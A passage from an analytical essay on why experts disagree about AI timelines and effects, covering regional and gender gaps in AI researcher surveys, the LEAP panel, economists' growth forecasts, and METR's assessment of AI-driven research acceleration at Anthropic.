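Vavova, Elga and Christensen agree here because the schools are evenly matched and openly disagree. Vavova and White would disagree with each other if the dispute between the schools ended because all of Harvard's philosophers came to accept the distinction. On White's view, Cohen would then have little reason left to worry, but on Vavova's he should still worry if he learned that both departments now taught the distinction in a way that would have convinced students even if it were false.

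Elga and Kelly differ even on what the philosophers should believe while the disagreement lasts. If the arguments actually support the distinction, Kelly's view lets Cohen keep some of his extra confidence and requires the Harvard philosopher to move more than halfway. If the arguments favor Harvard, Cohen should move further. Since each philosopher will believe that the arguments are on their own side, both may feel entitled to keep their confidence unchanged, and at least one of them will be wrong.

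The choice between these views matters less to someone outside both schools who has to pool their opinions. An outsider who can't assess the arguments can only consider how reliable each school is. Without independent evidence that one school is more reliable, the pooled answer is 50%, however many graduates each school has.

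## AI researchers by region of training and by gender

AI researchers' forecasts also differ by where they studied. The question of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive may one day have an answer, unlike the dispute over the analytic/synthetic distinction, but planners need a date before then. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America. Three later surveys of authors at leading AI conferences found a gap in the same direction.

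### Which forecasts differed in 2016

Forecasts from the two countries with the most respondents were as far apart as those from the two regions. The 36 people who had studied in China put the 50% date 28 years away, and the 53 who had studied in the United States put it 76 years away. Grace and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Region predicted the date, but a researcher's citation count and years in the field did not. The typical North American respondent's date was about 2.9 times as far off as that of a comparable respondent from Asia, and the typical European respondent's date was about 1.7 times as far off.

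The size of the gap depended on what people were forecasting. The table shows the forecast number of years until each kind of work has a 50% chance of being automatable.

| What machines could do | Trained in Asia | Trained in North America | Gap (years) | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson's job | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
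| Surgeon's job | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher's job | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 30 | 74 | 44 | 2.5 |
| Every occupation | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

The groups nearly agreed about truck driving, where self-driving vehicles already gave them some evidence. They were also fairly close, in proportion, about their own job, AI research. They disagreed most about the broadest questions, on which nobody had much evidence. Some of the figures are noisy, since only 97 people in all answered the question about every occupation. Researchers trained in Asia expected machines to take over every occupation five years before machines could do AI research, which is impossible because AI research is itself an occupation.

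### How the survey turns many forecasts into one date

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year and reported the year when this average reaches 50%.

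The date when the averaged curve reaches 50% can be very different from the average of people's dates. Suppose three researchers each give HLMI a constant yearly chance of arriving, and their curves reach 50% after 10, 30 and 200 years. Their dates average 80 years, but the average of their curves reaches 50% after 31 years. Averaging the curves limits the influence of very late answers but doesn't remove it. If one respondent in five answers "never", the other four must average 62.5% before the averaged curve reaches 50%.

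A group's date therefore depends partly on its most skeptical members. The North American date could have been late only because a minority thought HLMI was extremely distant. The regression makes this unlikely, because it compares individual researchers' dates using a method that gives little weight to outliers, and it still finds a large difference.

The choice of pooling method has a fairly small effect. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) described each person's curve by two numbers and took the median of each number across all respondents. Applied to the 2016 answers, this method gives 2058, three years earlier than the original date.

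### Did the gap last?

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked conference authors when machines would reach an easier target, doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. Respondents trained in Asia again gave earlier dates than those trained in North America. The paper reports that the dates were 49% earlier, but it treats a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The correct figure is a little under 40%.

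This result is weaker than the one from 2016, and it is not significant after correcting for the number of variables Zhang and colleagues tested. Their fullest model had 16, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would make at least one look significant more than half the time. But the correction is perhaps too strict here, because it guards against picking out whichever variable happens to look interesting, and this one had already stood out in the 2016 survey.

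Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers trained in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those trained in North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The pooled date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which contacted about 4,271 authors and received 738 replies. It moved up to 2047 in the October 2023 survey, which reached 2,778 authors from six publication venues.

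In 2023, the 624 respondents from Asia who answered the question expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This gap isn't directly comparable with the old 44-year gap, which was between different groups. If pooled dates are treated as simple weighted averages, which is only roughly right, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years in 2016, against 52 for everyone else, and in about 17 years in 2023, against 28. In both surveys, people trained in Asia expected HLMI to take about 60% as long as the others did. The gap has halved from about 22 years to 11 mainly because everyone's forecasts have become shorter.

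### Wording

In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities reached a 50% probability after 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34. Because the two groups differed only by chance, this 17-year gap is almost entirely an effect of the wording, and it is larger than the 11-year gap between regions. In 2016, region had the larger effect. Asking for years shortened individual forecasts by about 29%, whereas training in North America nearly tripled them.

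The raw answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) show the inconsistency. Among respondents who gave a year, the median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years, but among those who gave a probability, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. In 2016, the median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, but the median estimate of the chance that machines could do every occupation by then was 0.01%. In 2023, the pooled dates for when machines could do every task and every occupation were 2047 and 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. They note that the questions about occupations came after several about particular jobs, and that only the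 HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

These effects did not create the regional gap by themselves, because both versions of the HLMI question were randomly assigned across all regions. They could still contribute to it if people trained in different places respond differently to the same wording. The 2016 answers hint at this. Respondents from Asia expected the automation of every occupation to be about 3.5 times as far away as the automation of every task, compared with 2.3 times for respondents from North America. The gap between the regions was proportionally smaller for occupations than for tasks, as one would expect if the two groups had understood the HLMI question differently. In years, however, the gap was larger for occupations. With so few respondents, neither comparison is strong evidence.

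### People who trained in one region and work in another

In these results, "Asia" refers to where respondents took their first degree. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents had been undergraduates in Asia, but only 9% had earned or were earning a doctorate there, and 12% worked there. Even if everyone working in Asia had trained there, about seven in ten of the researchers trained in Asia were working elsewhere. The regional gap is therefore largely between people who now work in the same countries, often in the same departments.

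If researchers took their forecasts from the people around them, those who had moved from Asia to North America should have come to forecast like their new colleagues, and the gap should have been small. The cause is more likely something they brought with them, such as an attitude to technology or a way of answering survey questions.

The evidence is indirect because the published forecasts are grouped by where researchers earned their first degree, not where they work. It would be useful to compare three groups: people who trained and work in Asia, people who trained in Asia and work in North America, and people who trained and work in North America. Moving would seem to matter if the second group's forecasts fell halfway between the other two groups', but not if they matched the first group's. However, people choose whether to move, and the students who leave Asia for a doctorate in machine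 learning may be the ones who expect the most from the field, so the gap could come partly from selection.

Where someone earned their first degree is also an imperfect sign of where they grew up. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that it is wrong for up to 20% of people. If upbringing causes the gap between groups, these errors mix the groups and make the measured gap too small.

### Exchange and interest

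Researchers from both regions publish at the same conferences and read one another's papers, so they already share most of the technical evidence. The gap remained despite this, which counts against the idea that one side simply lacked information. But many researchers evidently did not know that there was a disagreement, unlike the Tokyo currency forecasters, who regularly saw every industry's average. In 2016, more than half of the respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would come. In 2023, 44% said so, and only 10% said "a lot".

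Self-interest explains little here. Having a first degree from Asia or North America gives researchers no obvious stake in an early or late date. Their employer might, but that is a separate question from region, and academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability of extinction in 2023.

### Accuracy

HLMI has not arrived, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. Levermore (2023) checked which of them AI had reached by February 2023. The median forecasts implied that AI would have reached about 9, and Levermore judged that it had reached 10. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always said 50%.

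Levermore then rescaled all the researchers' dates to test whether they had been too optimistic or too cautious. Their score would have been 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Randomly swapping their forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31, so they had some idea of which abilities would come first. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

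These scores are for the whole panel, with no breakdown by region, but the rescaled versions happen to resemble the regional forecasts for HLMI. The pooled forecast was 45 years. The Asian forecast was shorter by a factor of 1.5, and the North American forecast was longer by a factor of about 1.6. If the regions had disagreed this much about the milestones, both would have scored worse than the panel by nearly the same amount. They probably disagreed less, since their forecasts for truck drivers were close.

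Such scoring also involves judgment. Levermore judged that the Atari milestone, which required AI to beat professional testers at every game, had not been met. Zhang and colleagues counted a similar milestone as met in 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system. They also found that only 2 of the 2016 milestones had happened by January 2022, while the forecasts implied about 4. A gap that size could easily be due to chance.

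The median respondent in 2016 gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. As of late 2026, chatbots routinely write high-school essays that would earn good marks and translate as well as a fluent amateur. Levermore had marked both milestones as unmet.

Two of the four milestones that respondents had put further off were matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition (35 years) and producing theorems fit for top mathematics journals (50 years). AI has gone well beyond the student competition. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, one of its models found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.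 The 2023 survey had listed solving a problem of that kind as a milestone, which respondents expected about 20 years after AI could write a bestselling novel, or 2043 at the earliest.

These surprises fit shorter forecasts better than longer ones, which gives some support to the researchers trained in Asia. The whole panel also moved toward their view. In 2023 the pooled date was 2047, almost exactly the date that respondents from Asia had given in 2016 (2046) and 43 years before the North American one (2090). This support is limited because revised forecasts are not outcomes, and a group that always leans early will look good whenever progress speeds up, just as importers did while the yen was rising. HLMI also requires physical skills, and progress in mathematics is little evidence about those.

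In 2016, researchers trained in the two regions estimated that the automation of AI research was 109 and 124 years away, and both estimates may be far too late. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development the month before, under human supervision. If the rest is automated within a few decades, both groups will have been wrong by far more than the 15 years between their estimates.

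### What might explain the regional gap

The gap would be informative if *local evidence* explained it. Researchers in Asia may have seen automation that others had not, which would fit the retail figures, since respondents from North America expected the automation of sales work to take twice as long. But most of the researchers trained in Asia worked elsewhere, and the forecasts for truck drivers hardly differed. Local evidence should also matter most for near-term questions about particular jobs, whereas the widest gaps were about all tasks and all occupations.

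*Optimism about technology* has slightly more support. In 2023, the median respondent from Asia gave a 15% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely well for humanity, compared with 10% for the median respondent from North America. For "on balance good", the medians were 30% and 25%. The differences are small, and hopes about outcomes do not seem to affect the dates researchers forecast. In the 2019 survey, researchers who expected HLMI to have better effects gave about the same dates as those who expected worse ones.

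The groups may also have read the question differently, for example by disagreeing about what counts as "every task". The main evidence for this is the uneven gap between tasks and occupations, which is weak evidence. A better test would give respondents from every region a few concrete descriptions of future machines and ask which ones count as HLMI.

*Culture* is the broadest explanation and the hardest to test, because it could act through optimism, how people interpret questions, or what teachers and newspapers treat as normal. It could explain why the gap persists among people who have left the region, but so could almost any lasting difference between people who grew up in different places.

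The cause is probably something researchers acquired before graduate school, and local evidence is the least likely of the four possible causes. The shorter forecasts could still be right, since a person whose upbringing made them hopeful about technology can be right about it, as Vavova's account of irrelevant influences allows.

### The regional gap on extinction

Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10% among those trained in Asia and 5% among those trained in North America or Europe. The Asian group's greater optimism may still be consistent with its higher estimate, since someone who expects powerful machines sooner could reasonably see both more promise and more danger in them.

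The gap disappears when the question is worded differently. All respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region. Either the two groups disagree about routes to extinction that respondents don't think of when they read the HLMI question, or the difference comes from how people answer.

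Round numbers make the second possibility more plausible. People who think a disaster unlikely tend to write 5% or 10%, and few write 7%. If 51% of a group answer 5% or less, its median is 5%, but if 49% do, its median may well be 10%. The median can therefore double when two people in a hundred answer differently. Comparing the full distributions would be more informative than comparing the medians.

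### Who answered the surveys

A gap between groups can also mislead if one group's members were less willing to respond. About 21% of the people contacted in 2016 replied, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. To see who was missing, Grace and colleagues compared a random sample of people who answered in 2023 with a sample of people who did not.

| Group | How common or likely to respond in 2023 |
|---|---|
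| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |

In the 2016 survey, people trained in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of non-respondents, a difference too large to be chance.

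The shortage of Asian respondents has little effect on the pooled date. If people trained in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate in 2023, they should have made up about 46% of the sample instead of 39%. With an 11-year gap, correcting this would make the pooled date less than a year earlier. But these comparisons cover only traits that the researchers could look up. They cannot show whether, within each region, people who answered expected more from AI than people who did not. The invitations should have reduced that problem by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would come.

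### Men and women among AI experts

Men and women disagree more about how beneficial AI will be than about when it will arrive. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women. Similarly, 53% of the men were more excited than concerned about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 30% of the women.

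The evidence that women and men forecast different dates is weak. Women gave somewhat earlier forecasts than men in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Only 25 women gave forecasts in 2019, and the estimate was uncertain enough that women's dates could have been anywhere from about 60% earlier than men's to 17% later, so the survey could have missed a substantial gap.

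The 2023 survey found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, whether good or bad. This partly agrees with Pew's finding, since people who expect moderate effects are less likely to be enthusiastic. But it does not fully explain that finding, because the same tendency should also make women less likely to predict disaster.

Both results mix forecasts with value judgments, because an expert who says that AI will be good for the country is predicting what will happen and judging whether it would be good. Suppose two experts both expect AI to raise average incomes by 10% and to leave 3% of workers permanently without a job. One thinks the gain outweighs the loss and answers "positive", while the other thinks the opposite and answers "negative". They disagree only about values, so what happens over the next 20 years can't settle their disagreement.

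Now suppose both would call AI's effect positive as long as permanent job losses stayed below 5%, but one expects 3% and the other 8%. They give the same two answers as before, yet this time they disagree about a fact that unemployment figures will eventually settle. Evidence could change either one's mind, and averaging their forecasts makes sense.

Pew's question cannot distinguish these cases, and the 2023 question about outcomes has a milder form of the same problem. Anyone could recognize human extinction, but whether an outcome is "on balance good" depends on what a person cares about. Women may think moderate outcomes are more probable, need more convincing before they call an outcome "extremely" good, or use the middle of a scale more readily. Researchers could separate these possibilities by first asking how likely specific events are, such as a given fall in employment, and then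 how good or bad each would be. The extinction question already covers the first step.

Women may also have evidence that men lack. If female experts are more likely to study the people whom AI systems treat badly, or to be among them, their doubts could rest on cases that other experts seldom see. Standpoint theorists describe this kind of knowledge. It would show up in forecasts of specific harms and justify giving those forecasts more weight, provided that others could check the cases.

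About one in ten of the authors in the 2023 survey are women. By Pew's figures, about 60% of a panel with that share of women would expect AI to be good for the country, compared with about 50% of a panel with equal numbers of men and women. If the gap between men and women comes from their forecasts, the better way to combine the answers is to give more weight to whichever group has been more accurate. If it comes from their values, accuracy can't determine the weights, and choosing a panel means deciding whose priorities should count.

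## AI company staff, academics and economists

An AI researcher's employer, unlike their first degree, can give them a stake in when HLMI arrives. Toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm people, are a useful precedent because some work for industry and others for universities or government agencies.

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. They spent almost a year testing questions that both groups could answer. Asked whether a 1 in 10 million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical was too small to worry about, 30% of the public did not agree. Another question described birth defects in a region where people had used pesticides and asked whether the pesticides were the cause. Others asked how far animal tests predict harm to humans.

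Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. They were somewhat more confident that animal tests are generally valid, but less confident than the others when a test showed that a chemical causes cancer. Kraus and colleagues called this pattern an "affiliation bias".

The reversal looks like bias, since animal tests shouldn't become less relevant to people when the result is inconvenient, but there may be good reasons to doubt cancer tests in particular. When Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) repeated the survey in Canada for *Intuitive toxicology II*, many toxicologists thought evidence of cancer in animals was a poor guide to human risk. Industry toxicologists may simply have held a stronger version of a respectable opinion. A British survey, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, also found that toxicologists in industry viewed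 chemicals more favorably than academics did.

None of this shows whether people's jobs shaped their opinions or their opinions influenced which jobs they took. Suppose 200 new toxicologists are evenly divided on whether a chemical is safe, and half will work in industry. If 60 of the 100 who think it safe choose industry, along with 40 of the 100 who don't, then 60% of industry toxicologists and 40% of academics will call it safe. Now suppose they choose jobs at random, so each group starts with 50 of each opinion. If 10 doubters in industry are then persuaded by their colleagues that the chemical is safe, and 10 academics who thought it safe change their minds, the figures are again 60% and 40%. A single survey taken after they have started work would get the same results in both cases. The Canadian survey does hint that opinions may come first, because toxicologists' technical judgments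 also varied with their worldviews, which people often form before they have an employer.

### A panel of 339 experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more recent comparison by employer and profession, in the field of AI. The panel (LEAP) consists of 339 experts who have received a set of forecasting questions each month since June 2025. The researchers looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, not a representative sample of everyone who works on AI. They sought highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, key technical staff at the leading AI companies, and influential policy experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

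The questions are more concrete than the one about HLMI. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and to use 7% of US electricity.

In the first three surveys, the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff were small and rarely statistically significant. The experts differed much more clearly from the public, whose median forecast for work hours was 10%. Individual experts also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

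Murphy and colleagues measured this disagreement by asking for ranges as well as single figures. For example, if two experts' central forecasts are 20 points apart and each expert is unsure by about 10 points either way, their disagreement and their individual uncertainty contribute equally to the total variation. Across LEAP's questions, 51% of the variation came from disagreement between individuals and 49% from each individual's uncertainty. The professions hardly differed, so most of that 51% must come from disagreement between people in the same profession. Knowing that a panelist works for an AI company therefore does little to help predict their forecast.

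However, a modest gap can be hard to detect when groups are small. Four equal groups would have about 85 members each. Answers to the Millennium question had a standard deviation of about 29 points, similar to that of random numbers between 0 and 100. Two groups of 85 would therefore have to differ by about 9 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so a real gap of 5 points would usually go undetected.

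Academics and industry researchers were just as close on risk in the 2023 survey of AI conference authors, where both groups gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. If AI researchers split the way toxicologists do, those in industry would have given a lower figure. Equal medians are weak evidence of agreement because so many people answer 5% or 10%, but industry staff and academics were also fairly close in Field's survey.

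### Company leaders' dates

The heads of the leading AI companies disagree with the panel much more than its members disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejects. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also said that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years.

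The panel's industry members didn't share their leaders' views, so this isn't simply a gap between industry and everyone else. If the leaders' dates came from what people inside the companies can see, the technical staff should have leaned the same way, since they work with the models every day. The leaders may know more than their staff about plans and budgets, but they are a handful of people who didn't answer the panel's questions and who became well known partly by making striking predictions. Selection is probably also strong, because someone who thought human-level AI was 50 years away would be unlikely to found a company to build it.

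### Did the experts give a 23% chance of rapid progress?

To compare its experts with the company leaders, the LEAP team wrote three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks. The first version of the paper reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

Critics objected that the survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. An expert might answer 23% for "rapid" because they see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will choose it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another might give the same answer while thinking rapid progress has almost no chance, because they are sure that progress will be moderate and that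 23% of panelists will call it rapid anyway.

A member of the research team defended the format, saying that a question about other people's judgment can have a definite answer, which lets researchers reward accurate forecasts. The team still changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. None of the options described AI stalling. The researcher replied that "best match" covers progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and mentioned that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Respondents evidently disagreed about what AI can already do as well as what it will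 do, and the question doesn't separate these disagreements.

The question's wording affects the comparison with company leaders more than the comparison between professions. All the professions answered the same question, so a misleading format would tend to shift their answers in the same direction. The leaders did not answer it, and their dates for human-level AI cannot be converted into a share of panelists.

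### Progress in AI and its effect on the economy

Two people can disagree about AI's effect on the economy because they expect different rates of AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of disagreement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents estimated the chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then forecast economic growth, employment and inequality in each scenario and overall.

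The table illustrates this with invented figures. A person's overall growth forecast is the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

| Forecaster | Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Growth expected in each scenario | Overall growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40%, 40%, 20% | 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Ben | 40%, 40%, 20% | 2.0%, 2.5%, 8.0% | 3.4% |
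| Carla | 20%, 20%, 60% | 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.0% | 2.7% |

Ana and Ben agree about AI but disagree about the economy. Ana and Carla agree about the economy, and their overall forecasts differ by only 0.3 points, even though Carla thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Ana does.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was the kind that separates Ana and Ben. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that disagreement about AI's economic effects comes mainly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Differences between the groups were again small compared with those within them. The median respondent in every group forecast annual growth of 2.5%, somewhat above the usual official projections of 2.0% or less.

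The result limits how much company staff could change economists' minds. Suppose an economist visited an AI laboratory and became certain that progress would be rapid. The economists forecast 3.5% growth in that scenario, so an economist with typical views would raise their growth forecast by about one percentage point. Any larger change would require a different view of how economies respond to technology, and seeing unreleased models would do little to change that view.

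Economists may share an error of their own. They explained their forecasts by pointing to past growth rates, slow adoption, an aging population and the history of earlier technologies. This is real evidence, but it could mislead all of them if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Theorists have not reached a consensus that would settle the question. Karger and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and models by others in which growth keeps accelerating because AI automates research as well as production. The effect on growth depends largely on how many tasks AI can take over, and above all on whether research is one of them.

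### What company staff can see

Company staff use models that the public has not seen, which gives them information that academics and economists lack. The best evidence on how useful this information is comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

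METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. That score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

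An outsider who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). The acceleration becomes clear once the unreleased models are included. They can be placed on the timeline because METR knew when most of Anthropic's employees had gained access to each one, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

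The assessment also worked as an exchange check, because outsiders saw the insiders' evidence. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After seeing the data, most of the team settled on about 2 times. One would expect this shift if company staff had information that others lacked. Deference to its hosts is a less likely explanation, since METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's public one.

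How much such information matters depends on the forecast. If someone expects HLMI in 20 years at the old pace, a lasting doubling of the pace cuts that to 10 years. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, which would give about 15 or 7 years. METR found no bottleneck holding progress back, but a year of data can't rule out one that slows it later.

There are several reasons to be careful with the figure of 2:

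- It covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on vaguer work may be slower.
- When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.
- METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

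The public also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measures of training, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Anthropic said that publishing the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and if it is true the staff do know something valuable, but outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the case.

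### Staff estimates of their own speed

Staff's reports about themselves are weaker evidence than the data. METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Anthropic's staff have since said in informal reports that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which sounds like a boast because the company's overall progress has only doubled.

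Cotra argues that the two figures are compatible because progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If algorithms used to contribute more than half, a smaller increase is enough. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

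Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, labor has to grow by the square of the desired speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the pace requires still more labor, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

The result is close to what the staff say, but Cotra calls it very uncertain, and it is sensitive to the second step. If experiments mattered twice as much as labor, the square would become a cube and the required speedup would be 8 to 27 times, even without ideas becoming harder to find. The calculation shows that the staff's estimate isn't absurd, but not that it is right.

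### What company staff stand to gain

Company staff also have money and a sense of mission at stake. When METR's assessment came out, Anthropic was preparing for its initial public offering, which Chan and Huamani (2026) describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as possibly the largest ever. Investors pay more for a company whose products are improving quickly. Staff may also have joined because they believed that powerful AI was near and that their company should be the one to build it, and that decision would look worse if powerful AI were further off.

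On this account, we would expect Anthropic to exaggerate its speed, but METR found the opposite. In August, the company said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

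A factor of 2 mattered because it is the policy's threshold. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

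A company can therefore gain from seeming fast to investors and slow to people who worry about safety. This makes the interest check hard to use, since someone can name a motive whichever way the company leans. Its staff may also have different interests from the company. An engineer who owns shares gains from investors' enthusiasm, while a researcher who wants stricter rules may gain from alarm.

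METR had interests at stake too, though fewer. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

### Accuracy so far

Two of LEAP's questions already allow a partial check on the panel's accuracy. The first is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Only one had been solved when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline.

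The event happened, so a forecast of 60% was on the right side of 50%. Its Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The most confident quarter of the experts scored 0.04 or better, and the most skeptical quarter scored 0.49 or worse.

The date is more surprising than the outcome. If an expert thought the chance was the same every year from mid-2025 to the end of 2040, a 60% chance overall would imply only about an 8% chance by November 2026. Most experts probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the early chance even lower. The early date suggests that the panel expected too little progress, though a single event could be a fluke.

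For the second question, in late 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

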